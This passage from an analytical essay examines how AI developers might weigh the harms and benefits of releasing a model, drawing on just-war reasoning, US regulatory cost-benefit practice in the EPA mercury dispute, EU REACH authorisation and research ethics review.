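Hurka is most sympathetic to ignoring remote harms when a country is defending itself from attack, and less so when it intervenes from outside. A developer is more like the outside intervener, because nobody forces it to release a model. This favours counting foreseeable criminal misuse in full and discounting, at most, the harms that adults knowingly do to themselves.

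### Rivals who would release anyway

Even a developer that accepts responsibility for misuse can argue that the misuse would happen without the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out a way to assess marginal risk that accounts for existing defences. Email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes such messages may add little risk. AI-generated images of child abuse, by contrast, may overwhelm the police who now deal with such material.

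Comparing a model with those already available is sound when the same people can already get an equivalent model and will still be able to whatever the developer does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible abilities, but finds that most evaluations do not make this comparison systematically. A comparison made on release day can also miss later changes. For example, users of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, can weaken its safety protections by training it further.

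The argument is much weaker when it relies on what a company expects its rivals to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Two invented cases involving developers A and B show how this happens. In the first, their models are interchangeable, so criminals need only one of them. In the second, software maintainers and the police can cope with one new tool but not with two at once. The benefits are all purpose-linked.

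| Who releases | Interchangeable: benefit − harm | Compounding: benefit − harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One developer | 30 − 100 = −70 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Both | 36 − 104 = −68 | 20 − 100 = −80 |

With compounding models, each developer compares its release with the present and finds only 5 units of harm. Both release, and together they cause 100 units. With interchangeable models, each developer assumes that the other will release, so it counts only the 6 units of benefit and 4 of harm that its own model would add, and its release passes with a net benefit of 2. Each developer is right about its own contribution if the other does release, but the two releases leave the world 68 units worse off than if neither had released.

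A developer can make its case look even better by counting its full 30 units of benefit against only 4 units of harm. This is a mistake, because a rival who would cause the harm anyway would also provide most of the benefit.

The argument also works only if the rival, B, is almost certain to release an interchangeable model whatever A does. If the probability of that is r, A's expected contribution is 2r − 70(1 − r), which is positive only if r is greater than 70/72, or about 97%. If B would release a year later, A is also responsible for the extra year of harm.

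One remedy is to divide the joint harm using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the harm each developer adds over every order in which they could release. An interchangeable model adds 100 units of harm if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so each developer's share is 52. A compounding model adds 5 if it comes first and 95 if it comes second, so each share is 50. The shares add up to the whole harm, and if the developers divide the benefits in the same way, both fail the test with either kind of model. But if B has already released an interchangeable model and can't take it back, the world would lose a net gain of 2 units if A refused to release its own, and A's share of the blame doesn't by itself justify that loss.

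McMahan discusses a similar problem in which a thousand people each press a button that causes one victim a barely perceptible pain, and together they torture him. McMahan tentatively thinks it would be wrong to kill them to prevent the torture, because each contributes so little, though some other philosophers disagree. But asking a developer to wait requires much less justification than killing the contributors.

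In its Risk Reports, Anthropic estimates both its marginal risk and the "absolute risk", or the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. For the interchangeable models, the absolute risk would be 104, which would reflect the problem that the marginal figure leaves out. But this affects the decision only if the developer is willing to hold back because of it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that minor marginal risks could add up over successive releases and eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, the risk doubles after about 14 releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each model with earlier ones a "slippery slope", particularly for open-weight models, because developers cannot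 withdraw them.

A fixed reference point prevents this drift. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares each scenario with the risk if nobody used language models, using historical frequencies where possible. Loss of control over an AI system has no equivalent without AI, so all of its risk counts.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. This pause may now be testing the claim that others would release anyway. The claim will look stronger if rivals soon release equivalent models with weaker protections, and much weaker if they slow down too.

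*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), the essay that announced the pause, argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on developers' choices, including which safeguards they build. If so, rival models are rarely interchangeable. A careful developer could use this to defend a release that draws customers away from a careless competitor. But criminals will look for the least protected model, so a safer product will attract the competitor's ordinary customers more easily than its criminal users.

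### Speeding up rivals

A release can also change what rivals do. Anthropic says in its February report that it may speed up other developers through investment and distillation, and also because they can learn from leaks or work out from its models how to improve their own. It calls all these effects "meaningful caveats" to its findings of low risk but doesn't include them in the risk ratings.

Harms from rivals' reactions could be large enough to reverse a decision. For example, a careful developer's model might cause 5 units of direct harm and bring 10 units of purpose-linked benefit, for a net benefit of 5. But suppose the release also raises from 40% to 60% the chance that a careless rival deploys a model with 60 units of expected harm. That adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 units of harm, which turns the net benefit into a net harm of 7. The release would still pass if the developer discounted the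 harm from the rival's choice by more than about 58%, but a rival's reaction to competition is at least as foreseeable as a crime.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence of how rivals react. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. They had much less to lose than an AI company does, so the results are better evidence that rivals react in these ways than of how strongly they react.

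Governments may respond in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

Acceleration may also reduce some risks. Anthropic suggests that if advanced AI arrives sooner, developers are more likely to build it with training methods like today's, which it considers less likely to produce dangerous goals than some alternatives. Less computing hardware would also be available, which could make later progress less abrupt. These arguments are speculative, but a developer that counts acceleration as a harm should subtract any risk it reduces.

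Restricting a model can reduce its effect on rivals. Mowshowitz mentions concern about accelerating others as one plausible reason for Anthropic to keep Model 2 internal. A coordinated slowdown would help more, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* supports a lawful and verifiable mechanism for one. Such a mechanism would let developers with interchangeable models, like A and B, both hold back.

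### Delayed cures and the choice of baseline

Withholding a model also seems to harm people. Suppose a developer justifies a release by its benefits for cyber defence, and medical researchers would also use the model to find a drug a year sooner. If the baseline is no release, the earlier drug is an incidental benefit, so it doesn't count. But if the baseline is the planned release, withholding the model harms the patients who die during the year's delay. Since the rule counts every harm, the excluded benefit now counts as a harm that the release avoids.

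A developer can recast any excluded benefit as a harm of delay in the same way. Shareholders lose money when a launch is delayed, so even lost profit could count as a harm to them. Unless the rule fixes the baseline for measuring harm, a developer can bring every excluded benefit back into the decision.

The simplest solution is to compare every release with no release, which matches the baseline Hurka uses for war. He adds that doing nothing may not preserve the world as it was. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, a settlement that rewarded Iraq would have encouraged other aggressors, so one benefit of fighting was avoiding that. Likewise, if a developer withholds a model for cyber defence, attackers will still improve their methods. The no-release baseline therefore has to be a forecast of what would happen without the release.

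The baseline for measuring a release's harms should not simply be a forecast of what the developer would otherwise do. McMahan shows the danger with the example of a state that would commit genocide if it did not go to war. Under that baseline, any war less harmful than the genocide would count as proportionate. Similarly, a developer that would otherwise secretly sell its model to a dictator could justify almost any public release.

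A status quo baseline measures harm against what people have now. Withdrawing a model therefore counts as harming those who already rely on it, such as doctors who use it to plan treatment. Taking it away from them resembles preventing a rescue, which McMahan considers easier to justify than killing but still serious. Never offering the model does not interfere with any rescue. The weakness of this baseline is that every release changes it. A developer could release a model for one purpose, wait until people depended on it for others, and then cite what they would lose as a reason not to withdraw it.

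If harm is measured against what people are owed, withholding a model harms them only if it denies them something they have a claim to. A hospital with a contract for access is harmed if it loses that access. Patients waiting for an undiscovered drug usually have no such claim, so for them the delay is a forgone benefit. People will disagree about some duties, because many think that anyone who can easily save a life must do so. But even if the patients have a claim, it is to help in finding the drug, and the developer could meet it by giving researchers restricted access without releasing the model to everyone.

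The no-release baseline, with an exception for duties that existed before the decision, would prevent most relabelling, but the developer would have to choose it before estimating the benefits and harms. But fixing the baseline doesn't justify excluding the drug. A patient who dies during the delay loses just as much whether an analyst calls the death a harm or a forgone benefit. McMahan thinks preventing harm generally counts for more than making well-off people better off, so a critic could agree to leave out entertainment and still insist on counting medicine.

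### A workable harm list

No developer can estimate 1,600 risks separately for every release. It can group them and decide in advance how to count each group.

| Harm | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Expected harm in full; for loss of control, the whole risk |
| Everyday harm to users and bystanders | Number of extra cases multiplied by average loss, including fraud and self-harm |
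| Harm that rivals already make possible | Deduct only what equivalent, available models would cause anyway, and treat benefits the same way |
| Faster development by rivals | Change in the probability of each dangerous release, multiplied by its expected harm |
| Diffuse harm to society | A range if possible, otherwise a written judgement of who is affected and how badly |
| Harm from withholding | Only losses to people with a prior claim |

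Diffuse harms will be the hardest to estimate. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, mentions effects on labour markets and human autonomy. Nobody can trace a fall in wages to a single model with much confidence. But a wide range would be a better estimate than zero, and developers with similar models could jointly assess their combined effect and each count a share of it.

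A developer can leave out small harms if all of them together could not change the decision, even at their highest plausible values. If a release passes by 20 units, the developer can safely leave out one harm of at most 1 unit, but not thirty such harms.

The list also needs updating. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts of a system when its training, tools or form of release changes. A company that publishes a model's weights also has to estimate before release what other people's modifications will do.

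## Regulatory cost-benefit analysis and the dispute over co-benefits

For more than forty years, US government agencies have had to estimate the benefits and costs of the major regulations they propose. Official guidance tells them to include side effects of both kinds, which makes the ledger symmetric. In 2020, however, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came very close to using a purpose-linked ledger when it judged a rule on mercury pollution. It weighed the full cost to power companies almost entirely against the benefits of removing mercury and similar poisons, and gave little weight to the thousands of deaths that the rule was expected to prevent by removing other pollutants.

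### How regulators add up gains and losses

To assess a rule, an analyst first decides who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. For each person with standing, the analyst estimates the rule's benefit b and cost c in money, usually from what the person would pay to get the benefit or avoid the cost. The rule's net benefit is the sum of b − c over all these people.

If a rule's total gains exceed its total losses, the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test in 1939. Suppose a rule is worth $50 to each of a million people and costs one industry $30 million. The winners gain $50 million, so they could pay the industry $30 million and still be $20 million ahead.

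But many philosophers object to the test because nobody has to pay the compensation. A rule passes even if the gain exceeds the loss by one dollar and goes to entirely different people, whereas McMahan would require a substantially greater gain in that case. Rich people can also pay more than poor people for the same benefit, so a sum that isn't adjusted for wealth gives their wishes more weight.

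Regulators put a money value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives a simple example. If people will pay $10 on average to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million. American agencies use values of more than $10 million in today's money.

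### Side effects in Circular A-4

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out the standard method in Circular A-4, where it tells agencies to look beyond a rule's direct effects to "any important ancillary benefits and countervailing risks". An ancillary benefit, or co-benefit, is a good effect that is unrelated or secondary to the purpose of the law behind the rule. A countervailing risk is a harm caused by the rule that its direct costs don't already include. OMB's example is a stricter fuel-economy standard for light trucks, which could reduce refinery pollution but also make the trucks less safe. Agencies have to meet the same standard of evidence for both kinds of effect.

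Side effects can matter more to people than the original aim. As RFF recounts, Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel, and the limit also reduced road deaths. Side effects can also count against a rule. When EPA regulated cement plants in 2010, it estimated the damage from the extra carbon dioxide that power stations would emit in powering the new pollution controls. In its guidelines, EPA (2024) tells its analysts to capture all relevant outcomes as far as possible.

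The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is now in force. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but the White House ordered OMB in January 2025 to reinstate it. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2023 version had applied to new proposals for less than a year. The passage on ancillary benefits and countervailing risks comes from the 2003 text, so agencies still have to count side effects.

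### Profit, surplus and transfers

This method counts profit rather than revenue. Suppose a customer would pay up to $30 a month for an AI model, the price is $20, and serving the customer costs the developer $12. The customer gains $10 (consumer surplus) and the developer gains $8 (producer surplus), so the sale adds $18 to the total, although the developer records $20 of revenue.

If the developer raises the price to $25 and the customer still buys, the developer gains $5 and the customer loses $5. This is a transfer, which moves money between people without changing the total. Winning a customer from a rival can also be a transfer. If the rival offered an equally good model at the same price and cost, it loses the $8 that the developer gains. An economist who counts a company's profit as a social benefit must therefore subtract what the company took from its customers and competitors.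 This correction could greatly reduce C, the commercial benefit of a release, even on a symmetric ledger.

Some critics think that cancelling out transfers hides what a rule is for. Equitable Growth (2023) gives the example of a rule that makes more workers eligible for overtime pay. Employers lose what workers gain, so the higher wages don't count as a benefit, even if they greatly improve the lives of people on low incomes. OMB's 2023 draft would have let agencies enter a transfer as a benefit to one group and a cost to another, which leaves the total unchanged but shows the redistribution. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center would go further and exempt tax and transfer rules from the White House's cost-benefit requirements (article excerpted in Speck 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*).

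### Standing and a thief's gains

GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) explains that the 2003 circular tells agencies to focus on effects on citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. The 2023 draft allowed more consideration of effects on foreigners. An AI developer that followed the 2003 approach could leave most of the world's fraud victims out of its main total.

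Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae asked in *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1986) whether criminals' gains should count. Suppose a thief breaks a $50 lock and steals a bicycle worth $400 to its owner but only $150 to the thief. If the thief has standing, the $150 gain counts and the theft costs society $50 + $400 − $150 = $300. Otherwise, it costs $450. A $350 security patrol that prevents the theft is therefore worthwhile only if the thief's gain is excluded.

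The economist Gary Becker included offenders' gains in his 1968 theory of punishment, and George Stigler objected two years later that there was no evidence that society valued them. Roman and Farrell, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis for Crime Prevention*, treat the offender's gain as a kind of consumer surplus and note that models of it are underdeveloped.

William Trumbull replied to Whittington and MacRae in 1990 that the compensation test, properly understood, already settles most questions about standing. Richard Zerbe argued in 1991 that legal rights settle them. A thief has no right to someone else's bicycle, so an analyst should not count keeping it from him as a loss. Zerbe's answer works for ordinary theft, but it makes the analysis only as fair as the law. Where the law allowed slavery, the analysis would count a slaveholder's loss when a slave escaped.

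This exclusion matters a great deal for AI. If a swindler uses a model to take $500 from a pensioner and both have standing, the $500 is a transfer and cancels out. A million such frauds would then add to H only the victims' distress and the time and money people spend committing and preventing fraud. Hardly anyone would accept that result, so even a supporter of the symmetric ledger has reason to exclude some gains.

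It doesn't follow that a developer should exclude its own profit. A company normally has a right to what it earns from lawful sales, whereas the swindler has no right to the pensioner's money. Zerbe's reasoning would exclude the profit only if the company had no right to impose the risks that made it possible. That may be true of a reckless or illegal release, but the analyst has to establish it before excluding the profit, because otherwise the analysis assumes the release is wrong in order to show that it is.

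### Mercury from power plants

In 1990 Congress told EPA to study hazardous pollutants from power plants and to regulate them if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". In December 2011 EPA issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limited mercury, other toxic metals and acid gases from plants that burn coal or oil. The equipment that removes these pollutants also removes fine particles (PM2.5), which cause heart and lung disease, and sulphur dioxide, which forms more of these particles in the air.

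In 2011, EPA estimated that the monetised benefits of reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves would be $4 million to $6 million a year. It estimated total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion, nearly all from reducing fine particles, including 4,200 to 11,000 fewer premature deaths a year. EPA expected power companies to spend $9.6 billion a year on compliance, according to the Harvard Environmental Economics Program's *Economists find EPA proposal to undermine protections from power-plant mercury emissions*.

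| Benefits counted | Benefits per year | Cost per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous pollutants only | $0.004–0.006 billion | $9.6 billion | about −$9.6 billion |
| All monetised benefits | $37–90 billion | $9.6 billion | about $27–80 billion |

The mercury figure was so low partly because EPA valued only one effect, the future earnings that children would lose because prenatal exposure lowered their IQ. It counted only children whose families ate freshwater fish they had caught for recreation. EPA left out people who ate other fish, possible effects on the heart, and the harm from the other toxic metals. The $4 million to $6 million therefore covered only part of the benefit the rule was meant to produce.

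Michigan and other challengers took the rule to the Supreme Court. EPA had decided that regulation was appropriate without considering cost, and considered cost only when it set the limits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held 5–4 that this was unreasonable. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, noted that the costs were 1,600 to 2,400 times the quantified benefits from reducing hazardous pollutants. The majority expressly left open whether EPA could have relied on the co-benefits, because EPA had not relied on them when it decided to regulate.

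The limits stayed in force, and most plants soon complied. In 2016 EPA considered the costs and reaffirmed its finding. It argued mainly that the industry could afford the costs, which came to about 3% of electricity sales. As a second argument, it offered the full comparison of costs and benefits, including co-benefits.

In May 2020, under the first Trump administration, EPA reversed the finding but left the limits in place. It first compared the costs with the monetised benefits of reducing hazardous pollutants, then considered whether the unquantified benefits could close the gap and decided they could not. Last, it considered the co-benefits of reducing particles. It refused to give these the same weight as the benefits the law was aimed at, and concluded that they could not justify a rule whose costs were so much larger than its targeted benefits.

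### The economists' critique and the 2023 reversal

*Deep Flaws in a Mercury Regulatory Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science* shortly before the final rule came out, criticised EPA's reasoning. According to the Harvard Environmental Economics Program, one of the flaws was that EPA disregarded large but indirect health benefits, contrary to basic economics. A death from fine particles is equally bad whichever regulation could have prevented it.

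Their two other criticisms would stand even if EPA was right to exclude co-benefits. EPA had overlooked recent research that identified important direct benefits of reducing mercury. It had also ignored how much the electricity industry had changed since 2011, which made the old estimates a poor guide to the rule's effects in 2020. The first error is more serious when only purpose-linked benefits count, because the whole decision then rests on one class of benefits, which EPA had measured badly.

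EPA restored the finding in 2023, under the Biden administration. It concluded that the costs had been much lower than expected, and that the benefits of reducing hazardous pollutants, including those it could not express in money, justified regulation on their own. The co-benefits strengthened the case. EPA therefore reached opposite conclusions in 2020 and 2023 even when it considered only the rule's own purpose, because it gave different weight to the benefits without a monetary estimate.

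EPA tightened the standards in 2024. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Weakened Mercury Emissions Standards for Oil- and Coal- Fired Power Plants* (2026) lists the changes as a stricter limit on particles, continuous monitoring, and a stricter limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. EPA limits particles as a stand-in for toxic metals, which are hard to measure separately. Plants therefore have to reduce particles to comply, even though the reduction is officially a side effect.

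### The argument from statutory purpose

EPA had a serious legal argument in 2020. Congress had asked whether it was appropriate to regulate hazardous pollutants. It had dealt with ordinary particles in a separate part of the Clean Air Act, which has EPA set national air quality standards and the states plan how to meet them. If EPA could count reductions in particles as a benefit of any rule, it could justify strict limits on almost any chimney emission and avoid the restrictions Congress had placed on regulating particles directly. Chief Justice John Roberts raised this worry when the Court heard Michigan v. EPA. He accepted that side benefits were welcome but wondered whether the large disproportion between them and the direct benefits showed that EPA was getting around those restrictions illegitimately.

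Business groups have long made a similar complaint. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell, says they think the government gives too much weight to particles when it sets limits on pollutants such as mercury and lead (Bracewell, 2026).

A related argument is that if removing particles is so valuable, EPA should write a rule aimed at particles, which might remove them more cheaply. This is like Hurka's last-resort condition, and the argument's strength depends on whether EPA is about to issue such a rule. If it is, those reductions belong in the baseline, and counting them again for the mercury rule would be a mistake. If it isn't, leaving the benefits out means ignoring deaths that the mercury rule would prevent.

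More recently, EPA has questioned whether reducing particles below the national standard has any benefit, since it regards air that meets the standard as clean. RFF replies that the standard is a policy choice, not a level below which particles are harmless. When EPA lowered the standard in 2024, it cited continuing evidence that the risk of death rises with exposure, with no safe threshold.

RFF's economists have called co-benefits "simply a semantic category of benefits" and see no economic reason to exclude them. They are right if the question is whether a rule makes people better off. But a court also has to decide what Congress authorised an agency to do, and a law can withhold authority even for very beneficial actions. The argument for counting only purpose-linked benefits is therefore much stronger as a limit on an agency's power than as an account of which effects matter.

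An AI developer can't easily use the legal version of this argument, because it usually defines its own purpose, whereas Congress wrote the Clean Air Act that EPA administers. The argument would be stronger if a legislature or an independent body set the developer's purpose in advance.

### EPA practice in 2025 and 2026

Early in the second Trump administration, according to RFF, EPA's analyses of major rules still put a money value on preventing deaths. EPA stopped doing so for particles and ozone on 12 January 2026. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) says that EPA announced the change in its analysis of a combustion turbine rule. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the 2024 proposal for the same rule came with an estimate of up to $670 million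 in health benefits from reducing the two pollutants. The final rule had no such estimate.

EPA's main reason was uncertainty: it argued that its earlier figures had given the public a "false sense of precision". A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that not monetising a health effect is different from not considering it, and EPA said it would resume monetising once its models were good enough. EPA also complained that most of the benefits of rules aimed at other pollutants had come from reducing particles and ozone. That complaint fits the turbine rule much less well than the mercury rule, because turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form both ozone and fine particles.

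RFF answers that EPA had for decades published ranges and confidence intervals alongside its central estimates. It also points out that EPA did not treat costs the same way. The turbine analysis has only six lines on uncertainty about costs and still states them in dollars. If uncertainty is a good reason to leave out a dollar figure for benefits, it is also a good reason to leave one out for costs.

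In February 2026 EPA repealed the 2024 amendments to the mercury standards, leaving the original limits in force. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) puts the savings in compliance costs at $670 million, over a period that the Harvard tracker gives as up to 2037. According to the National Law Review, EPA again argued that the benefits of reducing pollutants the law does not target should not drive the analysis. But it went further than in 2020 by assigning no monetary value to any health benefit. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the analysis lists heart attacks, strokes, asthma and lung cancer among the effects of breathing particles but does not estimate how many more cases there would be.

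EPA still took this approach in October 2026, when it proposed to relax rules for oil and gas wells. The summary in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) gives the expected economic gain from 2027 to 2050 in millions of dollars and lists the increase in emissions in tonnes in a separate table. Because the units differ, the emissions can't be subtracted from the gain, and the gain is the only total available. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) criticises federal agencies more generally for overlooking key benefits of the rules they are rolling back.

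Repealing a rule is an action too, and the extra illness it causes is a foreseeable harm. The purpose-linked ledger counts such harms in full and excludes only benefits unrelated to the action's purpose. The later practice does not follow this ledger, because the agency leaves out the extra illness.

### Testing both the rule and its repeal

Applying the purpose-linked ledger consistently to the 2011 figures rules out both the mercury rule and its repeal. The rule fails because its monetised purpose-linked benefits are at most $0.006 billion and its costs are $9.6 billion. Now suppose that EPA adopts the rule anyway and then, before companies have spent anything, considers repealing it to save the industry money. Repeal also fails, because its purpose-linked benefit is $9.6 billion and its harm is the loss of $37 billion to $90 billion in benefits, mostly lives saved.

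| Action | Purpose-linked benefit | Foreseeable harm | Purpose-linked ledger | Symmetric ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | $0.004–0.006 billion | $9.6 billion | Fails | Passes |
| Repeal the rule | $9.6 billion | $37–90 billion | Fails | Fails |

Counting only purpose-linked benefits therefore favours whatever is already in place, while counting all foreseeable benefits and harms favours the rule whether or not it exists yet. A bias towards inaction may be sensible when the action is a war, but it is much harder to defend when the action protects people, because thousands of them die each year without it.

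Hurka's rule about means would also exclude the prevented deaths, because the filters, not the lower mercury levels, cause the fall in particles. But the mercury rule's costs were financial, and his restriction is most persuasive for acts that endanger lives.

The mercury case suggests a limit on the scope of the purpose-linked ledger, though it is not a direct counterexample to using the ledger for releases, because releasing a dangerous model endangers lives. Suppose a developer adds a filter to stop people making biological weapons, and the filter also prevents a lot of fraud. Applying the ledger to the filter would mean ignoring the prevented fraud while counting every inconvenience to users. A defender of the ledger should apply it to actions that create serious risks for others and use a fuller count of benefits for safeguards against those risks.

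The strongest objection to EPA's excluding lives from the benefits it counted is that a life saved by accident is worth as much as one saved on purpose. That objection applies fully to the incidental medical benefits of an AI model, but it gives almost no support to counting the developer's profit or prestige, which the ledger also leaves out.

### A company's losses under REACH

European chemicals law allows a company's own losses to count in favour of a risky activity. Under REACH, the European Union's main regulation on chemicals, companies need authorisation to use certain substances of very high concern, including some that cause cancer. Under a threshold rule, the European Commission grants authorisation if the applicant shows that it adequately controls the risk. This rule does not apply to many substances with no known safe level. The Commission may then authorise a use only if its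 social and economic benefits outweigh the risk to health and the environment, and no suitable alternative exists.

The Commission has to consider what would happen if it refused the application, so an applicant can cite lost profits as well as lost jobs and losses to its customers. Economists at the European Chemicals Agency usually count lost profits for only a limited number of years. After that, they expect other firms to take over the sales, or the company's investors to put their money to other uses. The same reasoning treats a customer won from a rival as a transfer.

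The requirement to look for alternatives can stop a company from counting its losses. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled an authorisation for lead chromate pigments, used in paints and road markings, because the Commission had not properly established that no suitable substitutes existed. Under a similar law, an AI developer could count the revenue it would lose by withholding a model only after showing that no safer model or restricted release would meet its customers' needs.

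## Research on people, medicines and radiation: fields that exclude some benefits

Economic regulators have to count every important benefit of a rule, but some other regulators deliberately exclude some. A committee reviewing a drug trial ignores the money that volunteers earn, and the officials who later approve the drug ignore the manufacturer's sales. These restrictions resemble the purpose-linked ledger, but the reasons for them mostly differ from Hurka's, and one of the rules also excludes harms.

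### What a research ethics committee weighs

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the federal rules, reproduced in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* (2021), risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to those subjects and "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result". The rule does not list the sponsor's profits or the researchers' reputations as benefits.

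The rule also limits the board to considering risks and benefits that result from the research. If a patient would have had chemotherapy anyway, the board counts neither the tumour shrinkage nor the nausea it causes.

The same paragraph also excludes some harms. Boards should not treat "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as research risks. The Justice Department's version, in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, has identical wording. Suppose a psychologist studies which messages persuade people to reveal their bank details. The board can count the findings' value to fraud prevention, but it should ignore the chance that fraudsters will use them.

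The rule counts society's gains from new knowledge but leaves out the possible harms, so it leans the opposite way from counting only purpose-linked benefits against all foreseeable harms. Leaving out those harms makes sense for a local committee, which has no special ability to predict politics and might otherwise block studies whose results could be unwelcome. It would be a bad rule for an AI developer, who could then count a model's scientific value and ignore its use by criminals.

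### Payment

Volunteers often take part in research for the money, but the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, excludes payment from the weighing of benefits against risks. Its *Payment and Reimbursement to Research Subjects* calls payment a recruitment incentive. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) takes the same view. In 2013 HHS deleted a sentence stating this view from its guidance on consent, but only because the sentence concerned a review board's decision rather than a volunteer's. It added that volunteers may consider payment when they decide whether to join.

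*Evaluating the Impact of Incentives on Clinical Trial Participation* gives the usual reason for not counting payment as a benefit: a very risky study could look acceptable because it pays well. Suppose a study imposes 50 units of risk and produces 30 units of benefit and knowledge. It fails by 20, but if payment counted, the sponsor could make it pass by paying volunteers 21 units. Section 46.111 doesn't mention payment, and the exclusion comes from agencies' interpretation, so the article overstates it by calling it an express prohibition in federal law.

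An economist could reach the same result without restricting the benefits. Because the payment is a transfer, the economist would also count the sponsor's loss of 21 units, and the study would still fail by 20.

*The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* finds that all the standard guidelines exclude payment when counting benefits, but notes that the philosopher Alan Wertheimer disagrees and that volunteers plainly treat money as a benefit.

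### Direct, collateral and aspirational benefits

The bioethicist Nancy King divided the benefits of research into three kinds (summarised in Birko and Zawati, 2026, *More than one and less than many*). A direct benefit comes from receiving the treatment under study. A collateral benefit, such as a free medical examination, comes from being in the study, even for someone who gets a placebo. An aspirational benefit goes to society when the study answers its question. Boards traditionally count direct and aspirational benefits but not collateral ones.

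This can exclude benefits that patients value highly. In some trials of fetal-tissue transplants for Parkinson's disease, surgeons performed sham operations on the control group. According to *The Ethics of Sham Surgery in Parkinson's Disease*, defenders of the trials pointed out that these patients got free standard treatment, and a free transplant later if the procedure worked. Under King's classification, those benefits are collateral. A US bioethics commission had advised counting only direct benefits, so under its advice the free care could not help to justify drilling into a patient's skull.

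According to *Placebo in Surgical Research*, King had two reasons for leaving these extras out. Giving trial participants better care than other patients get might discourage hospitals from improving ordinary care. Investigators, who control the extras, could also use them to manipulate vulnerable patients into joining. Grady (2021), in *Benefits in research*, adds the worry that investigators could justify any level of risk by adding more extras.

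However, Grady cites the bioethicist David Wendler, who asks why reviewers count many kinds of risk but so few kinds of benefit. The Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the federal rules, called for reviewers to consider psychological, physical, legal, social and economic harms "and the corresponding benefits". Direct and collateral benefits are also hard to separate in practice. *Association of Perceived Benefit or Burden of Research Participation With Participants' Withdrawal* found that cancer patients ranked hoping for a cure among their main benefits. That hope could be a direct benefit, since it depends on the treatment, or a collateral one, since trying may itself be a comfort.

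The word "direct" matters most in research on children, because a board can approve more than minimal risk to a child if the study offers a prospect of direct benefit. Grady gives the example of a CT scan every six months. The scans may offer the child a direct benefit if doctors use them to change the child's treatment, but they offer none if researchers use them only to collect data.

First-in-human trials are harder to classify because they mainly test whether a drug is toxic, although a few patients may improve. Birko and Zawati describe the view that such trials offer no direct benefit because the researchers don't intend any. Kamm and McMahan had a similar disagreement about whether a good counts differently when nobody aims at it. McMahan's side looks stronger here, since a child whose cancer shrinks benefits just as much whatever the researchers intended. A board should still give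 very little weight to a small chance of that benefit.

Grady also describes a compromise that Friedman and colleagues proposed in 2012. Reviewers would weigh the total benefits of all the procedures that the study scientifically needs against the risks of those procedures. The useful CT scan would count, but a free dental check-up that the sponsor added to improve the balance would not.

### When the knowledge outweighs almost anything

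Counting only some kinds of benefit may make little difference if one of those kinds is very large. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* (Steel, 2026) proposes that boards divide the expected health harm to participants, after subtracting their own benefits, by the expected health benefit to everyone else, and consider a study proportionate if the result is below one.

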